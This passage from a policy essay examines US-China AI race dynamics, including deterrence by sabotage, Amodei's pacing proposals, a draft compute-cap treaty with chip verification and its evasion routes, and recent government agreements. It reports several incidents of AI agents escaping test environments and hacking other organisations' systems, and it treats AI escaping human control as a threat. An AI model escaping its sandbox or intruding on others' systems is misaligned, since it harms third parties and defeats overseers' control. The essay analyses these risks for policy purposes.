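Kreps would rather shorten the dangerous period than prolong it with a pause. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks very advanced AI could prevent such crises by forecasting, for instance, how a rival would interpret a blockade or what damage sanctions would do. If both sides had similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other.

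In 2025 she assumed that full artificial general intelligence was 15 to 30 years away, so going faster could shorten the period of uncertainty by decades. Her argument is weaker if the technology is only a few years away, as the recent acceleration suggests, because going faster would then save much less time. A forecast would also calm a crisis only if both governments trusted it, and neither is likely to trust a model that the other built.

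Kreps thinks moderate openness, such as publishing test results and disclosing how much computing power each side uses, would be enough. But she admits that a state that discloses its progress could lose out to one that hides it. She also sees advanced AI more as shared infrastructure than as a weapon. If it did bring a decisive advantage, the temptation to attack would be greatest just before a state gained that advantage, and a faster race would only bring that moment closer.

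Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence instead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises their argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival tries to build superintelligence alone, and will stop it by force. They could launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres or, if necessary, bomb them and their power supplies. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that expects its rivals to wreck such a project doesn't have much reason to start one.

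In principle, sabotage could prevent a race even between states that saw no danger of losing control. In the earlier example with invented payoffs and no risk of disaster, successful sabotage might leave the racing state with −1 for its wasted investment. Racing alone would then be worth less than shared restraint if the sabotage had more than a one in three chance of working.

The threat also has to be believable. A state that does nothing while its rival races gets a payoff of 0. If it attacks with a one in three chance of restoring shared restraint, its average payoff is 1. But if the attack could also start a war as bad as a disaster, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below about 9%. A government might believe the risk is that low for a hidden cyberattack, but it would find this much harder to believe for missiles fired at a nuclear power.

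Critics of deterrence point to several differences from the Cold War. Tan notes that a country that waited during the nuclear standoff kept its missiles and could still retaliate, whereas a country that lost a race to superintelligence might have nothing left to retaliate with. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls it a "comforting delusion" to expect deterrence to save us. Sabotage partly answers Tan's objection because it happens before the AI is finished, but the attacker must know when a rival is getting close. It would lose if it waited too long, and might bomb an ordinary data centre if its intelligence were wrong.

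Mueller, in the same collection as Kreps, describes how a state could protect its AI projects from attack by hardening or hiding its facilities, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals. Hiding facilities would make sabotage less likely to succeed, but could also make rivals more suspicious. It is hard to threaten retaliation for covert attacks, because the victim may not know who was responsible. Katzke and Futerman count attacks on AI projects among the main dangers of a race, so a plan that relies on such attacks could cause the war it is meant to prevent.

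Reassurance might be safer. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that American AI could provoke extreme preventive action even if a decisive advantage is impossible. They suggest that the United States show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries. That would be hard, because the next president can abandon the current one's promises.

### What the two governments say about the risk

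These arguments depend on how dangerous leaders think advanced AI is, and the American government's statements differ on this. Its 2025 AI Action Plan said that the inner workings of frontier models are poorly understood, which makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the administration cut back other work on AI governance but kept some on cybersecurity and alignment, where people recognise that catastrophic harm is possible. But when Hegseth said that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, he was describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which the danger is real but too small to justify waiting.

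By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged that neither country was ready to slow down, though they had plenty to discuss.

Chinese official documents have been more explicit about loss of control. A government-backed safety framework published in 2024 listed the risk that AI could seek power and try to take control from humans. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Sheehan, a China specialist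 at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

The Qiushi essay is good evidence that Party officials are now allowed to discuss the danger openly, since the Party uses the journal partly to tell them what it thinks. It is weaker evidence of what Xi would give up to avoid the danger. China is behind in AI and short of chips, so it would benefit from persuading the United States to slow down whether or not its leaders were afraid.

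Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking the risk more seriously, which would make a pause more likely. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have set up. But one of their main examples is Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump repealed. And most of their evidence comes from Western experts and the American public, who wouldn't decide whether China pauses.

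Neither government has said how likely it thinks a disaster is, and a large disagreement could be enough to cause a race. In the invented example, suppose Washington put the risk at 5% and Beijing at 25%. Racing while China held back would be worth 4.25 to the United States, more than shared restraint, so it would race whatever China did. China would prefer shared restraint, but it would race too if it understood how the Americans saw the risk. If American leaders privately think the danger is much greater than they say, they have a good reason to tell Beijing.

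## Proposals for slowing the race and enforcing limits

Governments that agree about the danger still have to decide what to slow down, by how much, and how to verify that the others have done it. A country can adopt some plans alone, but these do little to stop its rivals. Plans that would stop every country require governments that distrust each other to accept inspections.

### Pacing by one country

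In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Seven weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. On July 28, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" was published with 1,134 signatories, including Amodei, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

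Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories of an open letter wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if it ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but it expected the need to arise only "at some point in the future." Mowshowitz argues that the groundwork has to come first, because companies and governments that wait for an emergency will be too late to coordinate. He is probably right, though a company gives up very little by supporting tools that nobody is using.

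Amodei called for a slowdown in September. He was worried about the recent acceleration and the OpenAI incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with its task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was no better behaved could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had seen little point in the calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers have plenty to study in current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk.

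His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with their governments' help. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

In November he proposed five principles for an American law. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

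- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or stop internal training and use.
- Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside every frontier company.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
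- The government would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The newest idea is a waiting period before a company can use a new model for capabilities research. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Under a 90-day wait, a company that finished a much better model on March 1 couldn't use it for this research until May 30, though its researchers could keep using the old one. Evaluators would have three months to look for problems before the new model could influence its successor.

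Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exception for safety and security work. It also delayed the main training run for its next model from November to January at the earliest. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the 14-day version was shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days because AI companies are under pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Anthropic had sold shares to the public that month.

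In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates how long these measures would delay AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days on every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. The postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. These estimates all come from one model and are very uncertain.

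Some critics think this is hardly slowing down. After the September essay, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50, when Häggström thinks the driver should stop. After the November essay, he changed the proposed speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

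Amodei doesn't want to stop, partly because of China. In September he made coordination with China the last step of his plan and stressed how hard it would be to verify. In November he focused on American law. His answer to people who worry about China, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips.

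Whether the United States is far enough ahead depends on which estimate of the lead is right. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Such a lead would cover most or all of the delay that Lifland predicts. If the lead is three months, as the gap in public models suggests, a two-month delay would use up most of it and a five-month delay would put the United States behind. China might slow down too, since its companies learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much.

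Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead could last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and convince Beijing that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would restart research but go as slowly as possible without losing the race.

Even a modest domestic slowdown needs government help. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that companies haven't agreed on whether to limit what their models can do, how much computing power they use, or how they divide that power between research and customers. An agreement between competitors to slow down also looks a lot like a cartel, so the government might have to protect the companies from antitrust law.

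The leaders of OpenAI and xAI supported the September plan, but Trump showed no interest and China's foreign ministry called it fearmongering. Singer thinks Beijing could change its mind if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

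### A bargain under pressure

Beijing has reason to refuse an equal slowdown, because the United States would still be ahead at the end. If both countries worked at half speed, China would need six months to cover the ground it can now cover in three. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and offer to give up throttling if both countries agree to slow down.

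To illustrate such a threat with invented numbers, suppose Beijing values finishing first at 10, finishing second at 0, and a pact that keeps it in second place at 3. If it thinks it has a 40% chance of winning a race, racing is worth 4 and it refuses the pact. If throttling would cut its chance to 20%, racing is worth only 2 and it accepts. But it would want to leave the pact once it thought its chance of winning exceeded 30%. If the pact were worth 5, perhaps because it let China catch up, Beijing would accept it without any threat, and the pact would last longer.

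The United States has leverage over China. China still depends on foreign companies for advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. Chinese companies make usable AI chips with older tools, but the process is very inefficient. This leverage will shrink as China's industry improves, and China could retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

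For the threat to work, Beijing must also believe that the United States will tighten controls if China refuses a deal and relax them if it agrees. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy as divided between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and calls a middle path more likely than either. That would undermine Salib's plan, because half-enforced controls are a weak threat. Amodei wants to seek China's cooperation without relaxing export controls, which would keep the threat strong but leave the United States with less to offer.

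A former State Department arms control expert writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government has little willingness to make or keep robust commitments on AI safety. The Center for American Progress is more hopeful. Its *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the two countries start by defining the most urgent dangers and sharing research. If the arms control expert is right, any agreement worth having must let each side verify the other's compliance.

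### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, thinks that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, so it wants governments to forbid this. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement of more than fifty pages, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents as one example of what governments could sign. There have been few such drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* admits that it wasn't written by policymakers or experts in international law, and expects governments to divide the work among several treaties.

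*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform in a training run. Members would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twenty times the cap to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The draft would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, but people could keep using current AI that is safe.

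Halting the training of new frontier models in both countries is a better offer to China than equal pacing, because the American advantage in computing power would matter much less. American companies would keep the better existing models, but their lead wouldn't grow.

### How inspectors could check

Inspectors would start by counting chips, because a frontier model needs thousands of them and few companies can make the best ones. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most leading AI chips. Inspectors at the factories could record each chip as it left and later check that it was where its owner said. The MIRI draft would require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost roughly half a million dollars.

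Inspectors would then look for undeclared data centres. A site with 100,000 H100s uses about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, so satellites and electricity records could probably reveal it. Sixteen H100s use no more power than a small restaurant, so inspectors would have to find them through sales records, informants or luck.

An owner could also be honest about where its chips are but lie about what they do. To check this, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that each chip regularly store a fingerprint of the model in its memory, a short code that anyone can calculate from the model but that doesn't reveal it. The owner would keep full records of its training runs. When inspectors picked a chip, the owner would have to produce the records of a run that led to the chip's fingerprint. A sealed computer that both sides had examined could repeat a small part of the run and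 report only whether the run was genuine and within the limit, so the inspectors would never see the model, the data or the code.

Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If they checked a random 1% and a cheat was using 1,000 chips for a banned training run, they would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of missing all of them. If the cheat was using only 100 chips, they would miss them all 37% of the time.

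Much of the technology for verifying limits doesn't exist yet. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent", and a chip's records are unreliable if its owner can alter its software. Until better chips are available, inspectors could use cruder methods, such as living at the data centres or cutting the fast connections between groups of chips. Without those connections, the chips could still run models for customers but would be very slow at training a large model together.

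The biggest gap would be chips hidden before the count began. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. If 1% of the roughly 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China stayed unregistered, those chips could complete a training run at the cap in a little over four days.

Anyone breaking the limits could also disguise training as ordinary use, because when companies train models by having them practise tasks, the chips spend most of their time generating answers, much as they do for customers. Armies would resist letting foreigners into their data centres. A thief could also copy a finished model onto a few drives and carry it out of a data centre. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

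In a trust dilemma, imperfect inspections could still be enough. A small hidden project may be tolerable if it would take many years to produce anything dangerous.

### How long a cap would last

Nobody knows how much computation the first truly dangerous model would take, but suppose it is 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, a thousand times the cap. The hidden 1% of smuggled chips would need about 12 years to train it, so the treaty would seem to have a comfortable margin.

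Cheaper computing would reduce that margin. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a run at the cap costs about $1.4 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost about $170,000 six years later. Many more organisations could then afford to break the cap, and they would have fewer chips to hide.

Better algorithms weaken the treaty because they make a permitted run more powerful. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months per halving, the computing needed would fall a thousandfold, or about ten halvings, in 6.6 years, and a legal run could then produce the dangerous model.

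AI could shorten that time by helping with the research. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast because of AI's help, according to The Straits Times. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* suggests that software progress might become ten times faster once AI can do all AI research, though bottlenecks might prevent this.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Computing needed halves every | A legal run is dangerous after |
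|---|---|---|
| Slow end of Epoch AI's range | 14 months | 11.6 years |
| Epoch AI's central estimate | 8 months | 6.6 years |
| Twice the central estimate | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| Ten times the central estimate | 0.8 months | 8 months |

Cheating gets easier at the same rate. After three years at the central estimate, the hidden chips that would have taken 12 years to complete the dangerous run would take about six months.

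Members could lower the cap to keep up. To stay a thousand times below the dangerous level after 6.6 years, they would need a cap of 10²¹ operations, which a single H100 can do in a month. Inspectors would then have to track individual chips, including many bought for harmless purposes.

This is why the draft also restricts research. If the ban cut algorithmic progress to a quarter of its central rate, the original cap would last about 27 years. But a pair of researchers is much harder to find than a data centre, and a government looking for them would need to watch a lot of scientists. A cap on computing can therefore gain several years, or possibly much less if existing models can do most of the research. Governments would need to use that time to make AI safe or to build something better than a cap.

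Lifland would also use computing limits in a domestic slowdown, by capping how much computing companies use for AI research. He prefers this to Amodei's fifth principle, under which officials would have to judge whether a model's safety had kept pace with its capabilities. Counting operations is easier than deciding whether a model is safe, but a cap on research computing would also become less effective as algorithms improved.

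### How far nuclear arms control is a guide

Anthropic's June proposal used agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American. The main one was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. They had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The two governments didn't trust each other, but they managed to verify the treaty. American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where they could X-ray railway cars to tell a permitted missile from a banned one without learning everything about its design.

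AI is harder to control than missiles or nuclear material. The chips used to train a dangerous model also have civilian uses, such as helping hospitals read scans, and a trained model can be copied almost for free. Limits on computing power also become outdated faster than limits on bomb material. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long treated about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months.

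Cheating also matters more if a small lead in AI could be decisive, as Aschenbrenner argues. Even the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eventually failed over cheating. Its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. It had detected the violation but couldn't get Russia to stop, so an AI treaty would need a plan for responding when inspectors find a violation.

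Beijing may also find the Cold War precedent unattractive. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation with a Chinese counterpart, who was reminded that the superpowers took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Arms control didn't cause the Soviet collapse, but a Chinese official who links the two will be wary of American invitations to slow down.

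### Who would gain from the limits

Karpf objects that the industry shouldn't police itself, and that the man proposing a speed limit runs the leading company. Big companies can also afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, so they may welcome rules that keep competitors out. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

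Parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as self-interest. He wants states to be free to pass laws stricter than the federal one, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually want the opposite. The rules would also exempt small companies that are far from the frontier. But evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to offend it, and the government would need enough experts of its own to be able to disagree with Anthropic.

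A waiting period can favour the company in second place. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a rival that trained a slightly weaker model under the same rule could use that model for research immediately while the leader waited. This makes the rule less likely to protect a leader, but it also gives the leader a reason to abandon the rule if it is voluntary. A law could fix this by making every company near the frontier wait, though it wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

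The treaty raises a more serious worry about power. Its inspectors would know where nearly all the world's advanced chips were, and its members could punish countries that refused to join. The MIRI draft would let members go as far as sabotage or military attack to stop a project that threatened to create superintelligence. If the United States and China led enforcement, Brazil or India might reasonably see it as two superpowers reserving the technology for themselves. A ban on research would also give governments a reason to watch their own scientists, and even an elected government could misuse its powers to do so.

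It would help to separate monitoring from enforcement, so that one body counts chips and publishes its findings while governments decide together how to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency works roughly like this, since it has inspectors but no army and refers violations to the UN Security Council. An agency that could use force would be more effective but also much more dangerous. Without that power, the agency could not stop North Korea from expelling its inspectors in 2002 and testing a nuclear bomb four years later.

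The limits would also have to apply to the governments enforcing them. If the American and Chinese governments could keep secret projects above the cap, even for safety research, the treaty would give a few officials in each country exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Each government would need to admit inspectors from the other, and preferably from third countries, to its own data centres, which are the sites both governments most want to keep closed.

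## What governments have agreed so far

Governments' agreements on AI mostly concern weapons, emergencies and company procedures. None requires anyone to slow AI development, and none includes anything like the inspections or caps on computing power that researchers have designed. The agreements can be compared by what they limit, whom they bind and how anyone checks compliance.

| Agreement | What it limits | Whom it binds | How anyone checks |
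|---|---|---|---|
| US-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | How armies test and supervise AI | No one legally; more than 50 states endorse it | No checks |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China, politically | No checks |
| Trump-Xi dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Nothing | The United States and China, politically | No checks |
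| White House Accord, September 2026 | How companies control their frontier models | Six American companies, voluntarily | Auditors who report to each company's board |
| Trump-Xi understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Major military action without a human, by the American account | The United States and China, by the American account | No method announced |

### Promises about weapons

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Countries that endorse it promise to check that AI weapons comply with international law, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. These are good precautions against accidents, but neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration, and a country that ignores it faces no penalty. When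 Hegseth later told the American armed forces to put speed first, the other endorsers had no formal way to object.

The first draft also committed states to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They gave up little by doing so, since neither country was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision. The statement is still the clearest limit on military AI that the two have accepted, because both governments published it.

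The statement covers only the final decision. An AI system doing the job of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false alarm in 1983, could report an attack and recommend a response without violating the statement, as long as a leader gave the order. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) warns that building AI into the two countries' military decisions could be destabilising. In a 2021 position paper, China also listed miscalculation and escalation among the dangers of military AI.

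Talks on autonomous weapons under a UN treaty on conventional weapons have moved slowly. They began informally in 2014, and in 2023 governments gave a group of experts until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. Many states want to ban autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and to regulate the rest. The talks run by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for further discussions, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year later the United States joined Russia in opposing a similar resolution.

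No treaty that specifically limits autonomous weapons is in force. China supports a ban in principle, but only on weapons that, among other conditions, nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon. It would be hard to check compliance with a stricter ban, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner could turn one into the other with a software update.

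### The dialogue and the incident channel

American officials proposed the incident channel when Treasury Secretary Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The channel would let each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said the two leading AI powers needed more transparency between them.

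After the summit, each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The texts agree on a dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, but the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term the Chinese text doesn't use.

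The two meanings of "superintelligence" could cause confusion in negotiations. President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and on September 29 he ordered federal agencies to do the same. Researchers who want a treaty against superintelligence mean AI far more capable than any human. If an American official promised to keep "super intelligence" safe, Chinese negotiators would have to ask whether the official meant today's chatbots or AI that nobody has built.

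Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear what would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more specific. It required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. An equivalent for AI could cover agents that escape a company's control and attack computers abroad. Governments would find it harder to agree on whether to include the theft of a model, or a test in which a model showed a dangerous new ability, because reporting these would reveal secrets.

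The channel could be useful in a case like that of OpenAI's escaped agents. If such agents broke into a Chinese electricity company, Chinese investigators would trace the intrusion to American servers and might reasonably suspect an attack by the US government. By calling early, US officials could explain what had happened and give engineers the technical details they needed to stop the intrusion.

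The company might not tell the government in time, and Beijing might doubt an innocent explanation because a real attacker would offer one too. Beijing would have more reason to believe the call if it came before the damage was discovered, or included records that Chinese engineers could check. A definition that required prompt notice and a minimum set of technical details would therefore make the channel much more useful than a telephone number alone.

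The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

It is less certain that the dialogue has started. The White House promised an exchange "by November 2026", and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, said the next round would be in November. Xinhua's reports on the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 don't mention a session, and neither does a Reuters report on Bessent's account of the trip. Officials could have met quietly, or later in the month, but if there had already been a productive session, the leaders would have had good reason to publicize it. In an earlier attempt, American and Chinese officials held an AI dialogue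 in Geneva in May 2024, but they never held a second round under Biden.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an important agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways:

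- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These limits are quite different. Suppose a general orders an attack by 1,000 drones, which then choose their own targets. The attack would satisfy the third version but break the first, and whether it broke the second would depend on whether each strike is a "major" action. The third version would permit nearly everything that critics of autonomous weapons fear, as long as a person started the operation.

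Even the first version requires only that a human be "involved", and an officer with a few seconds to approve a target could count. It would also do little to prevent misuse at home, because a president with an automated army and one loyal officer could satisfy any of the three versions.

The Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control." A longer report in Chinese, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), includes the same remark. It uses the term "super intelligence" only in its summary of what Trump said, which lists it with farm products and energy among several areas for more cooperation.

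Both Chinese reports present human control as something Xi called for, and the agreement they describe is an action plan for a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". Xi's phrase is broader than Bessent's in that it covers civilian AI and applies to the danger of losing control of a powerful model, but it sets no specific requirements for either army.

The two accounts are compatible, since leaders can agree on something in conversation that one side leaves out of its public summary. Bessent was in a position to know, but he was also listing the achievements of the president's trip. A promise that appears in only one side's account is weak protection, because Chinese officers have no published instruction to follow and American officials have no Chinese text to cite if Beijing breaks it. The 2024 nuclear statement is firmer on this point, though it covers much less.

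By late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimal guardrails but hadn't discussed what that meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). In his speech at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting*). The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text on military AI, or a definition of an incident, would be good evidence that they meant to do more than express general concern.

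### Tighter chip limits in the same week

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Anthropic had asked for limits on this kind of remote access in its *2028* paper. The new restrictions were the American decision that week most likely to slow anyone's AI development, but they were not part of any agreement.

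Bessent saw no conflict between the two policies. He said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, and that the understanding about humans in military decisions had nothing to do with competition. His position is coherent, because two countries can both want to avoid an accidental war while each tries to build better AI than the other.

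The chip limits slow China but leave American companies free to go as fast as they like, so they aren't mutual restraint. If the limits work, they could provide the larger lead that Amodei wants, but nothing obliges American companies to use any of that lead to work on safety.

The Shenzhen meeting is weak evidence against Ding's prediction that tighter controls would immediately make China less cooperative on safety, since the meeting still went ahead, the mood was friendly, and Xi still called for cooperation. But disputes over chips and export controls remained, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Cooperation that required China to reveal or give up something would test the prediction much better.

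### The White House Accord

At home, the US government has relied on promises from companies. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

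- They monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any ability to help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and prevent it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

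The first layer responds to real failures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Monitoring during training matters because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. The outside auditor is also better than letting companies assess themselves.

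The accord's weakness is that when an auditor finds a problem, the report goes to the company's board, whose members have a duty to shareholders and may be under pressure to release the model before a competitor does. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. A board that took a bad audit seriously could delay a model, but the accord sets no level of danger at which the company must stop.

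The coverage also has gaps. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, isn't among the six, and neither is any Chinese company. The commitments concern companies' control of their models, so they do little about a government that misuses a model working as intended, such as a surveillance system that an auditor could certify as secure, accurate and reliable in following instructions.

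The two sides of the American debate understood the accord differently. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The text allows either reading. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write common standards, and it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress did that, the audits could become a real limit on the companies, especially if the auditors reported to a regulator that could block a model.

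### Britain's proposed compact

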